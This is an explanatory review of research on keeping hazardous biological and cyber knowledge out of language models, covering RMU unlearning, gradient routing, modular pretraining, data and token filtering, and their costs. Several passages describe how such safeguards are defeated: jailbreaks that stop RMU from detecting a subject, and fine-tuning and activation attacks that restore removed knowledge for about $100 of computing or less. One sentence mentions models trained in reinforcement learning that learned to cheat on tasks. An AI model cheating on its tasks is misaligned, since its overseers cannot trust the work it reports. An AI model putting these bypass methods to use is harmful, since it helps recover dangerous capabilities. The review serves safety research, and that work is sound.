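The model can satisfy the first term of RMU's loss if its early layers detect a hazardous subject and add noise. Once the activations reach $c\,\mathbf{u}$, that term is zero and nothing pushes the model to change further. RMU trains only three layers, and the rest keep their original weights. If an attacker removes the noise or prevents the detection, the later layers get normal input and work as they did before. Łucki and colleagues based their improved jailbreak on this idea, putting the attack at the start of the prompt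 to keep the model from detecting the subject.

A model can score near chance on a test of dangerous knowledge even when its weights haven't changed. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that only redirects activations while the model runs. It lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP from 43.1 to 26.5 percent, and its MMLU score fell by less than a point. All the knowledge was still in the weights, so a low score on a knowledge test can't show that an unlearning method has erased anything.

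The retain term limits how much unlearning can change a model, so Deeb and Roger tested whether it was preventing erasure by making RMU stronger and stronger. RMU eventually damaged the model so much that its accuracy on knowledge it should have kept fell to 25 percent. Even then, retraining brought back much of its accuracy on the dates it was meant to forget, so RMU had not erased them.

Some researchers try to make knowledge hard to relearn instead of erasing it. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) does this using gates, functions in many of a network's units that are almost flat when their input is strongly negative. Fine-tuning changes the weights that feed a gate in proportion to the gate's slope, so those weights barely change where the gate is flat. The method finds gates that matter for learning a forbidden subject and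 pushes their inputs into the flat range. This could slow an attacker down, but slow relearning isn't evidence that the knowledge is absent. An earlier defense against fine-tuning adds noise to the model's representations of harmful text, and Deeb and Roger still recovered the knowledge after trying a wide range of training settings.

### Copying the behavior into fresh weights

If the old weights still hold the knowledge, a developer can try training a new model through distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) applied this to unlearning in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*.

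Researchers first showed that a model's outputs reveal little about what its weights contain by training an ordinary model to imitate one that had never seen the data to be forgotten. Judged by outputs alone, this is the best result unlearning could achieve, yet a little fine-tuning still brought the knowledge back. They then applied standard unlearning to a model and trained a student with random initial weights to imitate it. The student learned the behavior in the teacher's outputs but not the knowledge that remained hidden in its weights, so restoring that knowledge through retraining was much harder.

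Training a student model from scratch takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a copy of the unlearned model with random noise added to its weights. More noise makes relearning harder but requires more distillation to repair the model. In small experiments, the strongest setting matched the resistance of a model trained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 percent of the computing. For a leading model, that would still be most of the computing needed for another pretraining run.

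### Preparing for removal during pretraining

In ordinary pretraining, any example can change any weight, so knowledge of virology ends up mixed with everything else. Gradient routing controls which examples change which weights. Training normally adjusts each weight $\theta_j$ according to the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if that weight changed. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask $m_j(x)$ that depends on the example $x$:

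$$\theta_j\leftarrow\theta_j-\eta\,m_j(x)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\theta_j}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. If the mask is 0, the example can't change that weight. A developer can use masks to send what the model learns from virology papers to a small region of the network, then delete the region after training.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). They masked gradients passing between units rather than at the weights, for the same purpose. In their main language experiment, they added units to a small model and trained it on children's stories, sending much of what it learned from stories about trees and forests to the new units. They then deleted those units and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

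When the labels covered every forest story, the method resisted relearning no better than RMU, after Cloud and colleagues corrected for the method's reduction in general performance. When many of the forest stories had no label, it did much better, outperforming even data filtering. They attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Labeled examples first create useful features in the chosen region. The model then uses those features to predict unlabeled examples on the same subject, so there is less need to learn them elsewhere.

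Cloud and colleagues demonstrated absorption with a model in which they routed only the token "California" to one number in the activations. After training, tokens such as "Oregon," "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also strongly associated with that number.

They also tried to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion weights by routing just 20 tokens, including "virus" and "vaccine," to one region of the model. Deleting that region badly damaged the model on all text, so they repaired it with 32 training steps on general text. They then retrained it on two virology documents. The retrained model gave the correct token about 17 percent less probability than the original did on virology text, and 3 percent less on general text (geometric means). The effect is modest, and retraining on two documents is a weak attack.

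### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that does less damage. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of each layer for the forget domain. In their largest model, this was one of 32 attention heads, the parts that combine information from different tokens, and 64 of 4,096 other units. The developer then sorts the training text into three groups and treats each group differently:

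- Text that is clearly in the forget domain passes through the whole network but changes only the reserved weights.
- Text that is clearly harmless passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the model learns to manage without them.
- All other text trains the whole network in the ordinary way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

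Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. They then fine-tuned it on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. This took 350 steps and 92 million tokens of biology, so an attacker would have to collect about two-thirds as much biology text as the roughly 137 million tokens in the original corpus. Strict data filtering required about the same amount. After unlearning with RMU, a model needed only 50 steps and 13 million tokens.

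The method needed 5 or 6 percent more computing to reach the same performance on general text. It also has to work when the labels miss some hazardous text. To measure how much of that text leaks into the rest of the network, Shilov and colleagues trained smaller models on stories in English and Spanish, then removed Spanish from the weights. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 1 million tokens of it, less than 1 percent of the unlabeled amount. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, though even the largest was tiny by current standards.

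These experiments measured only how well the models predict text. The models were too small to do anything dangerous, so it's unclear how much a given drop in prediction quality would reduce the help an attacker could get.

### One training run, several models

A model trained this way comes in two versions, one with the reserved weights and one without. A company could give the full version to vaccine researchers and the reduced one to everyone else. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer, next to a large core that is always active. If $E_1$ is the core, the other $E_i$ are the modules and $m_i$ is 1 for each active part and 0 for the rest, the output is

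$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

When the training text is about virology, the core and the virology module are both active. The module always learns from the text, but the core learns from it only some of the time (with probability 0.5 in the main experiment). Raising this probability makes the full model better at virology, but the core also keeps more virology knowledge when the developer switches the module off. When the text is general, the core always learns from it, and a random module is occasionally active too so that the core works well with or without a module.

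Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights on general text and on four special subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each subject has its own module that can be turned on or off, so one training run yields 16 possible models. Active modules didn't interfere with one another, even when all four were on, a combination that had never occurred in training. Training took no more computing than an ordinary run, whereas training five separate models would take five runs. The modules increased the number of active weights in the affected part of each layer by at most 10 percent.

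A developer can instead pretrain a model on general text and then train a small LoRA add-on for each subject. This simpler design worked about as well as GRAM when a customer needed only one subject. The main argument for GRAM's more complicated training is that performance generally got worse when Roland and colleagues combined several add-ons.

To test whether the knowledge was gone, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each reduced model on about half a million tokens from a removed subject. GRAM resisted this attack about as well as filtering did, but the attack mostly reversed an unlearning method that they applied after training. The results improved as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Part of this trend comes from the test, because the attack stayed the same size while the training data grew. Half a million tokens is roughly a fifth of what the smallest model would have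 seen on one subject, but about 0.2 percent of what the largest would have. A larger attack would recover more. They also trained the two largest sizes only once each, and they don't know how GRAM interacts with post-training.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used routing in post-training on models with up to 32 billion weights. They used it to remove a habit of cheating on tasks rather than dangerous knowledge.

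Keeping two versions creates a security risk because someone could steal the reserved weights or modules along with the rest of the model and have the dangerous knowledge without any fine-tuning. Before releasing open weights, the developer has to delete the reserved parts from the published files, since switching them off would give no protection.

### Moving knowledge after pretraining

Applying gradient routing to an already trained model isn't enough to get the same result. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge within finished mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks, or experts, only a few of which process each token. The method adds new experts, trains the model to move biology knowledge into them, and then deletes them. With only Shilov and colleagues' masking rule, accuracy on WMDP-Bio was still 68.4 percent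 after the deletion, because masking keeps new knowledge out of the original experts but doesn't remove what they already hold.

Two further training techniques moved more of the knowledge into the new experts, but deleting those experts still left 30.5 to 36.6 points of WMDP-Bio performance in the rest of the model. A separate cleanup step then removed that performance. Like RMU, the cleanup changes weights that still hold the knowledge, so a low score afterward could mean either that the knowledge is gone or that it remains but no longer shows up in the model's answers.

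## How is hazardous text filtered out of training data, and what does it cost?

A developer who wants to filter a corpus has to sort hundreds of millions of documents before pretraining starts. A large language model could judge each document fairly well, but running one over the whole corpus would cost too much. Developers therefore use simpler programs, which miss some hazardous text and discard a good deal of harmless text. These programs are cheap to run, and most of the downside of filtering comes from their errors.

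### A blocklist and a classifier

In a 2026 ICLR paper, O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter. The first stage is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. They used Llama 3.3 70B to extract scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing from biology papers that Li and colleagues had collected as text for models to unlearn. The model then checked each term for relevance to biological risk. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, though the final list still includes some as broad as "bioinformatics."

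The first stage clears any document that contains fewer than two terms from the blocklist, and it cleared 91.58 percent of the pretraining corpus. Looking up words needs no specialized chips, so it costs very little.

The second stage is a classifier that reads the documents the blocklist flagged. It is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, a language model with about 400 million weights that analyzes text instead of writing it. The training set had 198,184 documents, about a third on the hazardous topics. Almost all the expert-labeled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge can appear on the web in other forms, so the researchers had a language model rewrite papers as articles, lectures and exams, and added web pages that Llama had labeled. When a document is too long to read at once, the classifier scores it in pieces and rejects the whole document if any piece scores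 too high.

O'Brien and colleagues used the stages differently in two filters. The strong filter removes everything the blocklist flags, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining corpus, or about 35 million of 410 million documents, and 9.36 percent of the annealing data, a smaller and more scientific collection used at the end of training. The weak filter treats the pretraining corpus the same way, but it removes a flagged document from the annealing data only if the classifier also flags it. This lowered the share removed there to 4.96 percent.

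Running both stages on all the data took 0.83 percent as many arithmetic operations as training one model. About two-thirds of that went into writing and labeling examples for the classifier, which a developer would have to do only once. The share should also shrink for larger models. The work of filtering grows with the number of tokens $D$, and the work of training grows with $D$ times the number of weights $N$, so

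$$\frac{\text{filtering}}{\text{training}}\approx\frac{kD}{cND}=\frac{k}{cN}$$

where $k$ and $c$ are constants. With ten times as many weights, the same filter would take about a tenth of the share.

Filtering looks more demanding when measured in chip time. The filtering run occupied 80 Nvidia H100 chips for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours, while training a model took about 15,600. The filtering software presumably used the chips much less efficiently than training did, and a company could improve that.

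### What the filtered models knew

To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of annealing data. For the filtered models, they repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. They stopped at 550 billion tokens because the unfiltered model had passed 50 percent on WMDP-Bio and they wanted to save compute for comparing filters. All the models are weak by commercial standards.

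The table gives percentage accuracy before any attack. Guessing would score 25 percent on both versions of WMDP-Bio. The last column averages scores on MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter on pretraining corpus | Filter on annealing data | WMDP-Bio Robust | WMDP-Bio Verified Cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
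| Blocklist | Blocklist (strong filter) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist | Both stages (weak filter) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the Verified Cloze version, but well above guessing on the Robust version. On the Robust version, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above guessing, and the filters removed between a third and half of that lead.

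A filtered model might also score badly because the filter removed exam-style text along with the biology. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model on almost 100,000 multiple-choice questions, after running the blocklist over them. Both models gained about 2 points on the Robust test, and the gap between them hardly changed, so the filtered model's lower score seems to come from the missing biology rather than a lack of exam-style text.

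The table can't show which filter is best, because the sampling error on each Robust score, with 868 questions, is about 1.6 points, as large as most of the differences between filters. Nearly all of the weak filter's apparent gain in general performance comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model's LAMBADA score rose by almost 10 points after the practice on multiple-choice questions, so the score can evidently change a lot for reasons unrelated to biology. The strong filter's loss of 1.7 points on MMLU is probably a better sign of how much over-filtering harms general performance.

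Before any attack, filtering had no clear advantage over circuit breaking, which a developer can apply to a finished model for much less money. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better on the cloze questions. The case for filtering therefore depends on how well it holds up when someone fine-tunes the model.

### How classifier errors add up

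If hazardous documents are rare, most of the documents that even an accurate classifier removes will be harmless. Suppose a corpus of a million documents contains 5,000 hazardous ones, and a classifier catches 95 percent of them (its recall) but wrongly flags 4 percent of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). It removes 4,750 hazardous documents and 39,800 harmless ones, and leaves 250 hazardous ones behind. Almost nine in ten of the removed documents are harmless, even though the classifier labels 96 percent of all documents correctly.

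The share of removed documents that are hazardous is called precision. With $\pi$ for the share of hazardous documents in the corpus, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-positive rate, it is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

Precision falls as hazardous documents get rarer, so a test on a balanced set overstates how precise a filter will be in use. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, the blocklist caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents, and about half of what it flagged was hazardous. But more than a third of the test documents were hazardous, a far larger share than on the web.

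O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure error rates on the real corpus, because that would have required labeling a huge sample, but another of their filters allows a rough estimate. That filter removed a flagged document only if the classifier scored it above 0.5, and it removed 0.94 percent of the pretraining corpus. If that is close to the true share of hazardous documents, only about one in nine documents that the blocklist removed was hazardous. The researchers read a sample and found many false positives, including nontechnical pages about the economic effects of Covid and an item about monitoring droughts.

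A second classifier can keep most of the harmless documents in the training data with a small loss of recall. In the example, suppose it reviews the 44,550 flagged documents and clears 90 percent of the harmless ones and 2 percent of the hazardous ones. The filter then removes 3,980 harmless documents instead of 39,800, and leaves 345 hazardous documents instead of 250.

A model learns more from the hazardous documents that a filter misses when they repeat the same facts. At 95 percent recall, a fact that appears in one hazardous document has a 5 percent chance of surviving the filter. If it appears in 20, and the classifier's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them survives is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent. A single mention may not be enough for the model to learn the fact, but widely repeated knowledge is harder to filter out.

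Classifier errors matter less when the data come with reliable labels, which web pages lack. Genome databases record which organism each sequence came from, so the developer of a biological model can leave out whole groups of viruses. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for the genome model Evo 2 exclude viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

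### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the threshold score for removing a document catches more hazardous text and discards more harmless text. If the score $p$ were the true probability that a document is hazardous, the best threshold would follow from how bad each error is. Let $M$ be the harm from keeping a hazardous document and $K$ the loss from discarding a harmless one. Removing the document is better when $pM>(1-p)K$, or

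$$p>\frac{K}{K+M}$$

O'Brien and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0105 for their weak filter. By this rule, that threshold makes sense if keeping a hazardous document is about 94 times as bad as losing a harmless one. They didn't use this rule to choose it, but did little tuning and settled on a value that removed about 5 percent of the annealing data. Hazardous documents were also much more common in the classifier's training set than on the web, so a score of 0.0105 probably corresponds to a lower real probability, and the threshold to an even stronger preference for removing too much over removing too little.

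Rathi and Radford instead chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is useful for comparing classifiers, but it weights precision and recall equally, and a developer worried about weapons might not want that. The most direct way to choose a threshold is to pretrain a model at each of several settings and compare what the models know. This is expensive, but testing small models can give some idea of the results.

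### A better classifier can make a worse filter

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a post from Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested several filters meant to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, by pretraining models on the filtered data. They began with six classifiers, which ranged from a search for the names of hazardous things to Claude 3.5 Sonnet reading each document with written rules. One method compared an ordinary model with a model specialized in hazardous text, and flagged documents that the specialized model predicted much better than the ordinary one did.

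The researchers had no labeled documents for testing the classifiers, so they had Claude write some. It answered WMDP questions to produce hazardous examples and ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce harmless ones. On these examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules had an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model had 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers used the small model to scan everything. They also tried a two-step filter that combined the two models.

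The two-step filter failed. Models trained on its output did slightly better on hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data, even though Sonnet had been the best classifier in the test. The small classifier alone worked better. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones, and that examples may convey what counts as harmful better than written rules. A developer can't assume that the classifier with the best test score will make the best filter.

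Filtering with the small classifier lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Chen and colleagues call this a 33 percent reduction because the margin above the 25 percent expected from guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Even the unfiltered model did only slightly better than guessing. The filter caused no significant loss on general knowledge, prose or code. Overly aggressive filters mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

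This is a much weaker effect than O'Brien and colleagues found on their cloze test, though the models, subjects and tests all differ. In both experiments, the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same amount of text, so neither experiment measured the effect of training on less data.

### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard each document whole, but many documents mix hazardous and harmless text. Rathi and Radford found this kind of mixing in a corpus of educational web pages, with medicine as the subject to remove. Only about 23 percent of the documents contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18 percent of documents as medical, but half of the tokens in those documents were not medical.

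Models can also learn from short passages. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned a little French from phrases quoted in English web pages. To catch every short hazardous passage, a document filter would have to discard a huge number of mostly harmless pages. A token filter can remove a sentence about food poisoning from an article on farming and keep the rest.

The difficulty is labeling the tokens. Rathi and Radford did it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognizable subject. They took one that other researchers had built for Google's Gemma 2 9B and labeled tokens in these steps:

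1. Claude wrote a description of what each feature responds to and sorted the features into medical and nonmedical. After discarding those with unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600 medical features.
2. They labeled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded far more strongly than usual, by four standard deviations or more.
3. They extended the label to any neighboring token that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed.

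The last step helps capture whole phrases. In "insert the catheter," for example, the filter should remove all three words, not just "catheter."

Running Gemma over the full corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used 8.2 million labeled tokens to train a small classifier with 224 million weights. It reads the text in both directions, because the words after "virus" may show whether the subject is disease or computer security. They had pretrained the classifier partly on medical papers. On web pages, its F1 score was 0.894, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-Large, which is bigger and takes more compute to run.

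Rathi and Radford then filtered the tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens, but training doesn't teach it to predict them. If $m_t$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, the loss is

$$L=-\sum_t m_t\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t};\theta)$$

The model can still learn something about medical words because they help it predict the words that follow. The second method, removal, prevents this by also replacing each medical token with a blank placeholder, which makes the remaining text less coherent.

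To compare token and document filtering, the researchers trained models with 521 million weights, removing between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, models trained with token filtering were consistently better at predicting biology papers. However, a masked token still takes about as much computation as any other. *Flatter Tokens are More Valuable for Speculative Draft Model Training* (2026), a paper on training small helper models, reports that masking single tokens gave no meaningful speedup, while dropping whole examples saved all the computation they would have used.

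In models with 1.8 billion weights, token filtering lowered scores on two medical exams to about the level of guessing. Biology scores fell slightly, and scores in other subjects didn't noticeably change. The models' written answers were even worse. When the researchers asked how adults usually get botulism, a model trained with loss masking answered that the causes included bullying, peer pressure and social media. The model trained with document filtering connected botulism with contaminated food.

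### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

The 7,000-fold slowdown that Rathi and Radford report for their largest model comes from token removal. Document filtering gave a slowdown of only about 30-fold. With $L_f(C)$ and $L_b(C)$ for the losses that a filtered and an unfiltered model reach on medical text after pretraining with compute $C$, the slowdown is

$$S=\frac{C}{C_b},\qquad\text{where } L_b(C_b)=L_f(C)$$

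A large slowdown can come from a much smaller difference in loss. The loss of the unfiltered models falls roughly as a power of compute, $L_b(C)\propto C^{-\alpha}$, and substituting this gives

$$S=\left(\frac{L_f(C)}{L_b(C)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Because $\alpha$ is small, the exponent $1/\alpha$ is large. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean that the filtered model's loss was 2.4 times the unfiltered model's, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean that it was 1.4 times. Token filtering is still clearly stronger, but the difference in loss is much smaller than the slowdown figures suggest.

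The figure also seems to depend on extrapolation. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and compute in this kind of training grows roughly with the square of model size. The smallest unfiltered model would therefore have used about 1/900 of the largest model's compute, so a model that used 1/7,000 would be smaller than any in the series.

The trend is more reliable than the exact number. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect as the models grew, and token filtering was the more effective of the two at every size. This is encouraging for developers of much larger models, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filters miss.

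### When the labels are wrong

To see how much classifier errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random before filtering. The classifier already disagreed with the feature-based labels on 11 percent of tokens. If it is right with probability $a$ and the researchers flip a share $\rho$ of its labels, the new error rate is

$$e=a\rho+(1-a)(1-\rho)$$

Flipping 5 percent of the labels raises the error rate from 11 to about 15 percent. The first few additional errors made filtering much less effective, and further errors had progressively less effect. A developer may therefore gain more by improving a good classifier than by making the same improvement to a bad one.

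A poor classifier can still be useful if the developer sets a very low threshold for removing text. The filter then removes nearly all the hazardous text and much of the harmless text, but a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. In experiments with models of up to 521 million weights, stricter filtering gave a better balance between medical and other knowledge as models grew. Stricter filtering also made the models worse at everything, so the developer would have to use more compute to get the same general ability.

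Token classifiers may not need accurate labels for every token. Rathi and Radford also trained them on cruder labels, giving each token the label of its whole sentence or document, and the resulting filters were only slightly worse. When Rathi and Radford trained a strong classifier on labels from a weak one, the strong token classifier did better than the weak one, while the strong document classifier did worse.

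Random errors in a filter probably do less harm than systematic ones. Missing 5 percent of hazardous documents at random leaves only a thin sample of the subject in the training data, while a filter that misses every document in one language leaves in all the hazardous material written in it. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English text, which suited their English corpus, but companies train leading models on many languages.

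### What filtering costs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality as the main obstacles to filtering large corpora. The damage is easy to underestimate because general tests hardly cover subjects closely related to the one being filtered. A model could lose a lot of harmless virology knowledge without much change in its average score. Some of the knowledge that filters are meant to remove also has legitimate uses, so a filter that lowers a model's score on WMDP-Bio's questions about viral vectors makes the model less useful to gene therapists.

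A company can turn off refusals for a hospital or vaccine laboratory that has proved its identity, but this doesn't supply knowledge that filtering kept the model from learning. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one. The company could make the second model by training the filtered one further on the missing text, rather than pretraining from scratch. GRAM, Anthropic's modular method, would produce both versions in one training run. O'Brien and colleagues instead suggest giving trusted users a filtered model with access to a restricted library, because the model can still use documents supplied to it.

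Discarding data could also limit a model's general ability. This hardly mattered in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, because replacing the lost 8.42 percent meant training on the remaining corpus about 1.09 times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that repeating a corpus brings diminishing returns only after about four passes. But the paper also argues that when compute is plentiful and data are limited, it may be best not to filter a language model's training data at all. It concerns filters that remove low-quality text, not hazardous text, but a shortage of data would also make the harmless documents discarded by a safety filter more valuable.

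The largest cost comes from discovering after pretraining that the filter was wrong. A developer can train the model further on text that was wrongly removed, but has to pretrain again if the filter missed too much hazardous text, because unlearning mostly hides what the model has learned. This is a reason to set the threshold for removal low. Developers also can't save much by filtering only the last part of the corpus. Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40 percent of the way through training than when it began at the start.

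One pretraining run of O'Brien and colleagues' model took about five days on 128 chips, and the contract for all their runs was $476,000. A company that trains a leading model can't afford to repeat its pretraining for every filter it wants to compare, and most academic groups can't afford even runs as small as O'Brien's. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, cited time and expense as reasons why public research of this kind is rare. She said that the large companies have the resources but reveal little about how they pretrain their models.

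## How hard is it to teach a filtered model what it missed?

Anyone who holds the weights of a filtered model can fine-tune it on the kind of text the developer removed. In published experiments, this took far more training than undoing a refusal, but the computing still cost roughly $100 or less. Finding suitable text could cost an attacker more than that, which the experiments didn't include because the researchers already had the text.

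### The longest attack on a filtered language model

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 24,453 research papers that Li and colleagues had collected as biology text for models to unlearn. This helped the attacker a good deal, because the collection includes papers that the WMDP-Bio questions came from. Two passes through the papers amounted to 305 million tokens and nearly 10,000 training steps. They ran the attack four times, twice adjusting all the weights and twice training a LoRA add-on. Mixing in encyclopedia text didn't make the attack stronger.

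The attack by O'Brien and colleagues processed about 160,000 examples. None of the earlier attacks they found on safeguards for biological knowledge processed more than about 64,000, and the longest ran for 3,000 steps with one example per step.

The filtered models resisted fine-tuning better than the models with circuit breaking, either alone or combined with latent adversarial training. Fine-tuning had consistently undone earlier post-training safeguards within a few hundred steps, so O'Brien and colleagues put the filtered models' advantage over those safeguards at more than tenfold.

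The difference was clearest with harmless data. Training on Wikipedia text with the same settings quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on biology questions unchanged. A customer fine-tuning a model on harmless text could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident.

One attack that involved no fine-tuning did surprisingly well against the filtered models. It added a small change, optimized on 32 questions, to the models' internal activations. This raised scores on the multiple-choice test but not on the cloze test, where the model never sees the options together. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the change made the models better at multiple-choice questions in general. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack, and perhaps slightly more resistant to fine-tuning.

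The figure of 305 million tokens is safest to read as the size of the largest attack anyone has reported on these models. O'Brien and colleagues report that their models resisted attacks of up to that size, but they give no number of tokens at which a filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, instead describes the same result as the amount of training needed to recover the lost performance. Full recovery would take more than 305 million tokens if the models were still behind at the end, and fewer if they had caught up earlier. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a better attack might also need fewer tokens.

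The resistance seems to be specific to knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked two models with 1.7 billion weights that another team had trained, one of them on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. After about 1,200 training steps on harmful requests with compliant answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. Agreeing to a harmful request doesn't require rare facts, so a model can learn to do it from a few examples.

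### How much better than unlearning?

Rathi and Radford did define a point of recovery. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed archive until it predicted such papers as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered data. For each model, they used the attack settings that got there in the fewest steps. At 1.8 billion weights, the unlearning method RMU compared with filtering as follows:

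| Safeguard | Tokens needed to recover, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering by loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering by removal | 13 |

Document filtering, which O'Brien and colleagues used, did only a little better than RMU on this measure, so most of filtering's advantage over unlearning comes from token removal.

Before the fine-tuning attack, the RMU model looked much safer than the model trained with token removal, because its loss on medical text was about three times as high. That loss fell steeply within a couple of fine-tuning steps, so a developer who compared the two models only before fine-tuning would have picked the wrong one.

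### Protein models

The UK institute's study measured, in dollars, the cost of teaching a filtered model what it missed. It used protein language models, which learn to fill in missing amino acids in a protein sequence much as a chatbot learns to predict words. Biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations and design proteins. Developers usually release their weights openly, and someone could misuse the models to help design a dangerous virus.

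The researchers pretrained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on about 50 million protein sequences. They compared an unfiltered version with up to four filtered ones. The narrowest filter removed 0.11 percent of the data, consisting of proteins from families of viruses that infect humans. The widest removed 4.8 percent, which covered all viral proteins and their close relatives.

Filtering mainly hurt predictions about viral proteins. At 650 million weights, the widest filter lowered the probability given to the correct amino acid in viral proteins by about 15 percent (a geometric mean). For other proteins, the change was less than 1 percent at every model size. Filtering also removed much of the benefit of making models larger for viral proteins. Between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations rose by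 0.196, but with all viral proteins removed from the training data, it rose by only 0.071. For nonviral proteins, the two increases were almost identical.

But the effect varied across viral families. In the largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for more than three-quarters of the lost ability to predict viral sequences. The unfiltered models had performed best on this family, so their performance there had the most room to fall. For most other families, the researchers couldn't be confident that filtering had made mutation predictions worse.

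Fine-tuning on about 435,000 of the removed sequences then restored nearly all the lost performance. The table shows the compute and tokens needed to restore predictions for a group made up mainly of viruses that infect bacteria, starting from models trained with the widest filter. An exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. The table gives ranges because the researchers tested the models infrequently during fine-tuning, and the token counts are calculated from the compute and the model sizes.

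| Weights | Compute (exaFLOPs) | Tokens (billions) | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 0.26–0.39 | About $1 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.92–1.05 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 0.79–1.31 | $47–79 |

The dollar figures assume that the attacker rents Nvidia H100 chips and uses 34 percent of their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. For the most expensive case, the time on one chip is

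$$\frac{24\times10^{18}}{0.34\times 989\times10^{12}}\approx 71{,}000\ \text{seconds}\approx 20\ \text{hours}$$

At $4 an hour, this comes to about $80.

Performance on the more dangerous viruses cost less to restore. For the model with 650 million weights, restoring performance on pathogens on official control lists took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, or $4 to $6 of computing. Performance on influenza A and on other viruses that infect humans had already recovered when the researchers first tested the model, after at most about $2 of computing.

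The attack made the 650-million-weight model's predictions for nonviral proteins 1 to 3 percent worse, by the same measure of probability. The restored model was otherwise a good substitute for the unfiltered one. When the researchers trained both further on laboratory measurements of mutations, their average correlations for viral proteins ended within 0.001 of each other.

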